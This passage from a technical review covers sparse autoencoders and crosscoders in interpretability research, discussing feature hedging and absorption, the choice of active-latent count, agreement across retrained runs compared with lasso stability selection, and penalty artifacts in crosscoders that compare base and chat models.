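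### Feature hedging in narrow autoencoders

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied autoencoders with fewer latents than there are features. Ideally, each latent would represent only one feature. They found that if a feature with its own latent is correlated with a feature that has none, the latent also includes part of the second feature's direction.

The simplest case has one latent and two orthogonal features. The first feature occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the second in 5%. The second never occurs alone. If the latent reconstructs only the first feature, the average squared error is 0.05, all of it from the missing second feature. Changing the latent's direction to the first feature plus 0.24 times the second lowers the error to 0.038. This calculation ignores the penalty and the bias terms, and assumes that the latent takes the best value on each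 input. In the trained autoencoder, the second feature's share of the latent was about a quarter of the first's.

Reconstruction error causes this mixing, not the sparsity penalty. When one latent has to cover two features, a direction that mixes them gives a lower error than the correct direction for either one. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, did not remove the mixture, because the second feature appears only when the latent is already active. The same was true of features that tend not to occur together, except that the latent then includes a negative amount of the missing feature. A tied autoencoder also had its lowest loss when its latent mixed features. When the features had a weak positive correlation, a stronger penalty prevented the mixing, because a mixed latent would have been active on more inputs.

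Hedging in a language model has to be tested for indirectly, because the missing features are unknown. *Feature Hedging* added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then trained it and an unaltered copy for equally long. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents took over, their directions should shift more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. They did at every width tested on Gemma 2 2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and most strongly at 4,096 and below. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages drew most strongly on an old latent for "rel", an attribute used to link style sheets.

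Wider autoencoders therefore have less hedging but more absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, which use nested dictionaries, are meant to avoid absorption by requiring the first 128 latents, say, to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first 512, and so on. If a general latent in the innermost group doesn't fire on "short" because a specific latent further out does, that group's own reconstruction gets worse. But the innermost group is in effect a very narrow autoencoder, so it hedges.

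Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso weighted the groups so that hedging and absorption would offset each other, though the causes of both errors remain. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder weights, and absorption subtracts it. On a synthetic example with one general and three specific features, the right weight gave a nearly perfect result. On Gemma 2 2B, a compromise weighting improved several scores but not all. No single weight can cancel both errors for every feature, because the features differ in how often they co-occur.

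### The wrong number of active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the choice of k in a top-k autoencoder can determine whether it learns the right features. Researchers often treat this choice as a matter of taste, trading sparsity against reconstruction.

The synthetic data had 50 features, with directions at right angles to each other in a 100-dimensional space. The features' activations were correlated, and 11 features were active on average. The autoencoders used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents but lets the number vary from input to input. When that average was set to 11, the autoencoder learned the features exactly. At 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correctly. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

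With only 5 active latents, a correct autoencoder has to leave out about half of what is in each input, so a latent can recover part of what is missing by including some of the features likely to accompany its own. In this experiment, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features and held to the same 5 latents. *Sparse but Wrong* also proves that when the limit on active latents is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum, so gradient training leads away from it. With 5 features, 2 of them active on average, an autoencoder that started from the correct solution came to mix features in its latents when the limit was only slightly too low, at 1.8.

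A limit that is too high can also cause errors even when reconstruction looks excellent. In Bal's network, an average of only 1.6 of the 32 features were active, and the autoencoders had 128 latents. Here, a feature the network kept (there were 22) counts as "recovered" if its cosine similarity with some latent is at least 0.9, ignoring sign.

| Autoencoder | Average active latents | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
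|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| Top-k, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| Top-k, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |

Selecting the top-k autoencoder with the lowest error would pick the one that recovered the fewest features. The lasso example had the same problem, since a fit that explained 99% of the variance still included the irrelevant variable x₃.

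For a real model, nobody knows the correct number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents, because latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. On the synthetic data, this measure was lowest at the true value of 11. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active on average. Classifiers that used a few latents to recognise labelled properties of text also did best with autoencoders near that point. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active latents on average.

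It's not clear that 200 is right for every purpose. In one Gemma layer the measure was almost flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are too low. In *A is for Absorption*, the best single latents for first letters came from autoencoders with roughly 25 to 100 active latents, depending on the layer, so different features may well need different thresholds.

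JumpReLU encoders can learn a separate threshold for each latent, so the sparsity penalty λ needs less careful tuning. On the synthetic data, a wide range of λ gave close to 11 active latents. But when λ was high enough to push the number well below 11, the latents' directions overlapped more, much as they did with BatchTopK. An autoencoder whose limit was gradually lowered from 20 active latents to 11 during training found the right features, but one whose limit started at 2 kept many wrong features even after the limit reached 11.

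### Do the data determine the features?

Most of these examples are tiny, but *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test with correlated features, hierarchies and superposition. The standard version has 16,384 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained autoencoders on it with only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, so hedging could easily occur. *SynthSAEBench* reproduced several problems known from language models, including autoencoders that reconstruct the data well even though their latents match the true features poorly.

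Sparse autoencoders can fail to recover features even without hierarchies or a shortage of latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and matryoshka autoencoders explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A plain top-k autoencoder recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data.

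The regression theory suggests why this is hard. The lasso needs roughly 2k log p samples to find k active features among p, so finding 20 among 3,200 takes an activation vector with about 320 entries, even if the directions are already known. The vectors in this test had only 100 entries. The top-k autoencoder succeeded, so the directions can be learned at this density, and the other autoencoders' failures also reflect how they were designed or trained. Language models have far more dimensions, and it is unknown how crowded their features are.

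Most of the autoencoders failed to find the features in the *Sanity Checks* data, even though each data point almost certainly has only one code with 20 or fewer active features. The spark of a set of directions is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent, meaning that one can be written as a weighted sum of the rest. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for uniqueness: if the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different codes with m or fewer active latents. Random directions in 100 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 101, well above the threshold of 40 for 20 active features.

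The encoder may be part of the problem. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual encoder, a single matrix followed by a simple threshold, is too limited to compute the codes the uniqueness theory describes. But a more powerful encoder can improve reconstruction without learning the true features. *SynthSAEBench* found that matching-pursuit autoencoders, which select latents one at a time to explain what remains of the input, did this by fitting the noise from overlapping features.

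Uniqueness also doesn't guarantee the right features. *Enforcing Orderedness* cites a result that the features of a top-k autoencoder are unique, apart from order and scale, if it has exactly k active latents and no reconstruction error. Real autoencoders always have some error, but the "short" example can meet the condition exactly. Suppose the only inputs are words with just the "starts with S" feature and the word "short", which has both features. With k = 1, one latent for "starts with S" and one for the sum of the two features' directions reconstruct every input perfectly. Representing "short" with the features that generated the data would take two active latents, so the unique solution is the one with absorption.

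## Repeated fitting: stability selection and retrained sparse autoencoders

Repeated fitting works even on real networks, where nobody knows the true features. Statisticians developed it for the lasso, and under some assumptions they can bound the expected number of errors. Interpretability researchers now do something similar with sparse autoencoders, but without such a bound.

### Stability selection

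Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, proposed this procedure:

1. Draw a random half of the samples, without replacement.
2. Fit the lasso to that half at several values of λ and record which variables it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. For each variable and each λ, compute the selection frequency, which is the share of halves in which the lasso selected that variable.
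5. Keep every variable whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π for at least one λ.

They suggest a π between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that the choice within that range makes little difference.

One of their tests used measurements of the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate of vitamin B2 production in 115 samples of a bacterium. They left six promising genes alone and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across samples, which broke any link between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. With the λ that predicted best, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. Three of the six intact genes stood out from the shuffled ones when they plotted the lasso's coefficients against λ, and at least four did when they plotted selection frequencies instead.

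Meinshausen and Bühlmann also prove a bound on false selections, the irrelevant variables that pass the threshold. Let p be the number of variables and q the average number that the lasso selects from one half, counting a variable if any λ in use selects it. Then

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

With 1,000 variables, 30 selected per half and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 900 / (0.8 × 1,000), or about 1.1. A larger λ that selects only 20 variables per half lowers the bound to 0.5.

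The proof works as follows with the same numbers. Suppose the lasso has at most a 30 in 1,000 chance, or 0.03, of selecting a given irrelevant variable from a random half of the data. Two halves with no samples in common have independent errors, so the chance that the lasso selects the variable from both is at most 0.03², or 0.0009. A variable that passes the threshold is selected from at least 90% of halves, so when the data are split in two, it is selected from both halves in at least 80% of splits. Since the average across datasets is at most 0.0009, an irrelevant variable can reach 80% in at most 0.0009/0.8 of datasets, or about 0.0011. Over 1,000 variables, the expected number of irrelevant ones that pass is therefore at most about 1.1.

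The figure of 0.03 depends on two assumptions. The first, which is usually safe, is that the lasso does at least as well as random guessing. The second is that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, which roughly means that the lasso is equally likely to select any of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that the second assumption is stronger than one would like. They tested the bound on two real biological datasets, using made-up coefficients so that they knew which variables were relevant. The number of false selections stayed close to the intended level even though exchangeability probably did not hold.

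But exchangeability fails badly when an irrelevant variable resembles the relevant ones, as x₃ does in the three-variable example. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated such a case with 200 samples and 200 variables. Whenever x₃ had a correlation above 0.5 with both relevant variables, the lasso always selected it. If λ is set so that the lasso selects 10 variables per half, the bound at a threshold of 0.9 is 0.63 false selections, but x₃ alone is already one.

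### Varying the penalty as well as the data

Refitting on new subsamples cannot reveal this error, because the L1 penalty favours x₃ in all of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore also proposed the randomised lasso. For every fit, it draws a new penalty for each variable at random between λ and λ/α, for some α below 1.

The three-variable example shows why this helps. The ordinary lasso has to include x₃ because leaving it out would give it a covariance of 1.2λ with the residual, which is more than its penalty of λ. Now suppose each variable's penalty is λ or 2λ with equal probability. If x₃ has the penalty 2λ and at least one of the relevant variables has the penalty λ, that covariance is at most 1.8λ and the lasso can leave x₃ out. This happens in three of the eight possible combinations of penalties, so the selection frequency of x₃ drops from 100% to 62.5%. The relevant variables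 stay at 100% if λ is small. A threshold of 90% then removes x₃, but a threshold of 60% does not.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised lasso can find the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails. They still assume, roughly, that no small group of variables is nearly redundant, and the method can miss variables with small coefficients. In the gene test, all six intact genes stood out.

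Shah and Samworth (2013), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions from the bound. They draw the halves in complementary pairs, so the two halves of a pair share no samples. Their bound holds for any number of pairs, even one, whereas the original strictly applies only to an average over every possible half. But the new bound limits a different quantity, the number of selected variables that have a low probability of selection. With 1,000 variables, a lasso that selects 50 per half and a threshold of 0.6, the procedure keeps few of the variables whose selection probability is below average (under 5%), on average at most a quarter as many as a single fit to one half would select.

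This protects against variables that the lasso selects by luck, but not against x₃, which has a selection probability close to 1. Shah and Samworth argue that dividing variables into signal and noise does not help explain what stability selection does, since it can only favour variables that the underlying method selects often.

*On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (Nouraie and Muller, 2024) criticises step 5, which judges each variable at whichever λ favours it most. The paper instead prefers one λ for all variables, the smallest at which the selections from different halves agree well overall. On synthetic data with 50 samples and 500 variables, selections agreed poorly at the λ that gave the best predictions. Tuning λ for prediction can therefore make selection unstable as well as produce false selections.

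### Matching the latents of two autoencoders

In regression, x₃ is the same variable in every fit, but an autoencoder's latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run need not correspond to latent 12 in another.

Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, dealt with this problem for image features by retraining neural networks on resampled data. Two runs may learn different features that span nearly the same subspace, meaning that weighted sums of either set produce nearly the same vectors. Sankaran calls this subspace stability and distinguishes it from selection stability, which is how often a method selects the same feature after the runs are aligned. With enough training data, the subspaces were often stable.

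In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained top-k autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. To compare individual latents, they paired those of two autoencoders one to one, using an algorithm that maximized the total cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions, which the latents read, and once for the decoder directions, which the latents write. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

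By this rule, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of letters inside longer words.

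Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. For each latent, they measured a reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 autoencoders that contained a latent with a similar decoder direction. The mean rate was about 75%. About half of the latents, which they call stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10%, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5%.

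### Why the reported figures differ so much

A mean reappearance rate of 0.75 implies that two runs share about 75% of their features, compared with 30% for Llama. The two results differ in language model, number of latents and matching rule, which may explain the gap.

Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, and they let several latents match the same direction. Allowing repeated matches made almost no difference in their data, but ignoring the encoder can make a large difference. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both kinds of rule to the same autoencoders, trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also compares encoders.

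| Autoencoders | Latents | Directions that must match | Share matched in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 33,000 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | About 75% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, digits | 1,568 | Decoder | 48% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, digits | 1,568 | Encoder and decoder | 1.7% |

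A cosine threshold of 0.7 is also loose. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would fall far below it, but it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the strawberry example, the merged "red fruit" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the directions for "red" and "fruit". If one run merged the two features and another kept them apart, the runs would still count as agreeing under a decoder rule.

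Two latents with closely matching directions may still do different things, because they may be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its match from another run, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and number of latents. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes were not due to chance.

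The effect of dictionary size (the number of latents) is harder to predict. Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders shared a smaller proportion of their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found no consistent pattern. When they increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable latents rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2. We therefore have no simple way to correct the Llama figure for its larger dictionary.

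Agreement also depends on k, the number of active latents. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement at higher k, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the synthetic tests, however, a k below the true number of active features made the latents mix features, so greater agreement is not a good reason to choose a low k. An autoencoder with a k that is too low might agree with its retrained copies partly because they all mix features in the same way.

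Stability also depends on the type of sparsity pressure. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more latents than top-k ones, even at similar sparsity. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of the latents in an L1 autoencoder were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, compared with 52% and 10% in a top-k autoencoder with about as many active latents. But the L1 autoencoder explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the top-k one. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, a known bias that top-k autoencoders avoid.

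More data increases agreement between autoencoders, often long after reconstruction has stopped improving much. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of activation data from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was fairly close to the reference's, but only 2% of the features matched strictly, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. More data may not remove all the disagreement, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

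### What the unstable features do

In GPT-2, the unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Many unstable features responded to spelling patterns, such as words starting with "Tor". Stable features more often responded to phrases or to a word's role in a sentence, as in "so as to" and similar ways of expressing purpose.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much these features matter by removing random sets of them from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced its real activations.

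The decoder directions of the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues computed the main directions of this smaller region in one run and found that they described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those of the first. The unstable features therefore occupied nearly the same region in each run, but the runs divided it into features differently.

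*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* also found that stability is fairly predictable. A classifier using six statistics from a single run scored a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only how often each feature was active. Researchers may therefore be able to flag many unstable features without retraining.

### Making autoencoders agree

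Sparse autoencoders are often criticized because separate runs disagree, so several researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement. Higher agreement can mean that training now finds the network's features more reliably, but it can also mean that the new method steers every run to the same solution, whether or not it is right.

Using the same starting weights can be enough to make separately trained autoencoders agree. Archetypal autoencoders, which restrict each latent's direction to combinations of points derived from the data, seemed to be much more stable than ordinary ones. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes that stability to starting every run from the same directions. An ordinary top-k autoencoder with the same fixed start was even more stable. On a vision model, its instability score was 0.068, compared with 0.433 for random starts, and reconstruction quality hardly changed.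 The fixed start made the runs agree without providing new evidence about which features the vision model uses. Paulo and Belrose report a similar complication for Gemma Scope. Its developers used the same random seed for every autoencoder, so similarities between those autoencoders may partly come from the seed.

Jedryszek and Crook instead added a penalty on the sum of the autoencoder's squared weights, while still limiting the number of active latents. They fixed the length of each decoder direction, so in practice the added penalty acted only on the encoder. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M, using three random seeds.

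Among latents still in use, the share that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering also improved. Steering a model means adding a latent's direction to its activations while it writes, to move the text towards the concept that the latent supposedly represents. A language model judged 6.3% of attempts successful without the weight penalty and 13.0% with it.

The penalty also made about 90% of the latents collapse, leaving roughly 1,700. The shared latents went from under 2% of 16,384, or at most about 330, to 35% of 1,700, or about 600. So the number of shared latents probably increased, but by a much smaller factor than the percentage did. The starting percentage was also unusually low, since Paulo and Belrose found 42% for the related model Pythia-160M using a very similar rule.

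The steering result has a similar problem. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 latents from each autoencoder and tried steering only with those that had a valid explanation, using three prompts for each. All 300 had one without the weight penalty, but only 185 did with it. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls from 13.0% to 8.0%, and its difference from the 6.3% rate without the penalty could easily be due to chance. Counting them as failures may be too strict, since nobody tried to steer with them, but it shows how much of the improvement depends on leaving them out.

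Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the weight penalty helps mainly by finding a suitable number of latents. They left for future work a comparison with an ordinary autoencoder trained with about 1,700 latents. If the smaller autoencoder's latents agreed across runs just as well, the weight penalty would not be especially good at finding real features. Better steering is some evidence that the surviving latents are useful. But a merged latent can also steer well, since adding a "red fruit" direction may well make a model write about strawberries. A stronger test would be to apply the same penalty to synthetic data, where the true features are known, and check whether the latents that agree across runs match them.

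### Different dictionary sizes give different features

Even if every run found the same features at one dictionary size, another size might give different ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this with eight GPT-2 autoencoders that had between 768 and 98,304 latents, moving latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction added information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already represented there.

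They used decoder similarity as a quick way to separate the two cases. In an autoencoder with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768. One of these new latents responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder had therefore missed some information entirely.

Other latents in the larger autoencoders each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if they combined them. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the pressure for sparsity, which favours merged latents. For example, with three shapes and three colours, a small autoencoder could use six latents, one for each shape and one for each colour, while a larger one could use nine, one for each combination.

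To look for such combinations, they trained another sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the decoder directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents. It used about four of its latents to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, and they could depend on the size and sparsity limit chosen for the second autoencoder. The results are therefore evidence that the larger autoencoder's latents can be divided further, but not that these parts are the basic units.

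Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of sparse autoencoder gives a complete set of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. In the example with shapes and colours, every run with six latents might find the same six, and every run with nine might find the same nine. Both results would be stable, but they would describe the same network in different terms.

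### A new seed is not a new sample

Stability selection changes the data from one fit to the next. Paulo and Belrose kept the data the same and changed only the starting weights, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Doing this with the lasso would usually be pointless because its loss is convex, so every start leads to the same answer. The fits would agree 100% across seeds even if that answer wrongly included x₃.

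Retraining an autoencoder with different seeds shows how many different solutions training can reach, but it cannot show whether a feature depends on the particular text used for training. If a legal notice appears thousands of times in that text, the autoencoder may learn a latent for it in every run, and the latent will look stable. To find such cases, researchers would also have to train on different text.

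Retraining autoencoders also gives no bound on false features, so a reappearance rate of 95% does not imply any particular error rate. The proof of the bound for stability selection starts with a fixed list of variables and the chance that the lasso picks any given one by luck. An autoencoder has no such list because it can place a latent in any direction. The proof also requires non-overlapping halves of the data, but the retrained autoencoders all use the same data.

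A bound like Shah and Samworth's might still be possible. One could train a reference autoencoder on separate text and treat its latents as the fixed list, then train more autoencoders on pairs of non-overlapping halves of the remaining text and record which listed latents reappear. Shah and Samworth's proof does not depend on the lasso, so it should apply here if the documents are independent. But the bound would limit only the number of rarely reappearing latents that pass the threshold by chance. The procedure would also require training many autoencoders, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

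### Stable features can be false, and unstable ones real

Repeated fitting detects errors that vary between fits, but it misses errors that the penalty causes every time. In the x₃ simulation, for example, the lasso selected the irrelevant variable at every attempt. Feature absorption could be just as persistent in autoencoders, because a latent that absorbs a more general feature lowers the loss whatever the starting weights.

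Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem that also shows this limitation. It gives conditions under which an autoencoder trained on a random part of the data will, as the data grow, learn the same features as one trained on all of it. Both autoencoders must have the same training objective and come close to its best possible value, and all the best solutions must contain the same features, apart from their order. Nobody knows whether real autoencoders meet these conditions. Even if they do, the theorem only implies that the runs agree on the features that minimise the objective, which could include merged features such as "red fruit".

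High agreement between runs is still evidence against some explanations. A feature that appears in 95 out of 96 runs is very unlikely to be an accident of one set of starting weights, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of this agreement disappears when the underlying GPT-2 has random weights. But ruling out the penalty as the cause requires changing the penalty, as the randomised lasso does.

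Unstable features may also be real. Gerasimov and colleagues created synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, giving 80 of them unrelated directions and confining the other 20 to a single plane. Top-k autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two directions in a plane that are not parallel can be combined to give every other vector in it. An autoencoder can therefore represent much the same information with different sets of latents, and its starting weights partly determine which set it learns.

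Another experiment suggests that unstable directions can be useful in a real model. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the most stable features from many GPT-2 runs, built a new autoencoder from them and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder, but during training some of its latents moved to less stable directions, presumably because this improved the reconstruction.

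Researchers can allow for this by testing groups of features instead of single ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often the lasso selects at least one of a set of related variables. With autoencoders, researchers can check whether the latents from different runs span the same subspace, as Sankaran did for image features. This works only if they can identify the right groups, and Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they have not shown that every unstable feature in a language model comes from a shared subspace. When a feature does come from one, the label on a single latent depends partly on the random seed, even though the subspace is the same in every run.

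## Control experiments: changing the penalty, or removing the learned computation

If a finding disappears when researchers change only the penalty, the finding depended on the penalty. It might still be true, since the new penalty could be hiding it, so researchers also need an independent way to tell which result is right.

If a finding still holds after random numbers replace the network's trained weights, it may be accurate, but it cannot be evidence of learned computation. Similarly, when a pruning method finds a neat circuit even for a nonsense task, the circuits it finds for real tasks may not be evidence of learned computation either.

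### Features that only a chat model seems to have

Developers usually make a chat model by taking a base model, which continues text, and training it further on conversations. A preliminary note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, introduced the crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can show which features the extra training added.

A crosscoder takes the activations of both models on the same text and computes a single set of latents from them. Each latent j has one value, fⱼ, but writes two directions, one for each model. Training minimises the reconstruction errors for both models plus the penalty

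λ · Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. If a latent's base direction has a length near zero, the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model, and its feature seems to be new in the chat model. Researchers call a latent "chat-only" if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the L1 penalty can create chat-only latents for features that both models have, and describes two ways this can happen.

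Complete shrinkage affects features that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature has strength a in the chat model and b in the base model, and one latent contributes p to the first reconstruction and q to the second. With squared errors, the loss is

(a − p)² + λp + (b − q)² + λq

Each contribution shrinks separately by λ/2, or to zero if its strength is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a = 1 and b = 0.15, p is 0.8 and q is zero, so the latent looks chat-only even though the base model has the feature too. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would instead penalise √(p² + q²). That would shrink both contributions by the same proportion, so neither would reach zero without the other.

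Latent decoupling can split a feature that is equally strong in both models into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. A single shared latent with a value of 1 and a direction of length 1 for each model has a penalty of 2λ. The two separate latents have a penalty of λ each, so the loss is the same. The split can even be an advantage if the models use the feature on partly different inputs. An accurate description would then need three latents, one for the inputs where both models use the feature and one for each model's remaining inputs. Two latents, one per model, achieve the same loss and leave the third free to represent something else.

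A BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their size, should be less prone to both errors. It doesn't directly penalise the length of a direction, and a split pair uses two of the allowed active latents instead of the one that a shared latent would use.

### What changed when the penalty changed

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder produced only 134.

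A test called latent scaling checks whether latents that appear specific to the chat model really are. It finds the multiple of a latent's contribution to the chat model that best fits the base model's activations, then divides it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. If the base model has the feature at full strength on 70% of the inputs where the latent is active, the ratio is about 0.7. A feature that is truly specific to the chat model should have a ratio near zero.

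They also computed separate ratios for two parts of the base model's activations. If a chat-only latent fits the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, complete shrinkage is the likely cause. If it fits the part that other latents reconstructed, the cause is probably decoupling.

A latent counted as falsely attributed to the extra training if its ratio was above 0.6. The table includes two further comparisons, in which the extra training was on medical text or on reasoning problems.

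| Model after extra training | L1: latents that look new | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents that look new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The BatchTopK crosscoder's low error rates did not come from missing more of the real differences. In the Gemma chat comparison, it had 979 latents with both separate ratios below 0.4, while the L1 crosscoder had 201. Most of the 979 just missed the strict cut-off for "chat-only".

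Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's behaviour the latents captured. They added the chat contributions of chosen latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. When they used all the latents, each crosscoder reduced the difference by 78% near the start of a reply. The two crosscoders had therefore captured about the same amount of chat behaviour but divided it differently among their latents.

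They then took the 3,176 latents from each crosscoder that looked most specific to the chat model, judging by the lengths of their directions, and split each set into a top and bottom half by the same measure. With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the difference by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half. But when they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. So the L1 crosscoder had learned real chat features, but the lengths of its directions did not identify them.

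The penalty is by far the most likely cause of both errors, although the two crosscoders also started training with directions of different lengths. The loss formula predicts both errors, and latent scaling detects them in the L1 crosscoder without any comparison between the two crosscoders. An L1 crosscoder trained by other researchers also had them.

BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared latents. It ranks latents by their total contribution to both models, so a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model ranks above a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model. This could exclude genuine chat features. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but decoupling affected more of them, and the number that passed the tests did not rise.

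A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports a related problem. Features exclusive to one model tended to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things. Experiments with toy models suggest that competition for a limited number of latents causes this. A shared feature helps to explain both models, so an exclusive feature has to explain more to be allotted a latent. The proposed remedy is to designate a few features as shared and give them a weaker penalty.

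### What was specific to the chat model

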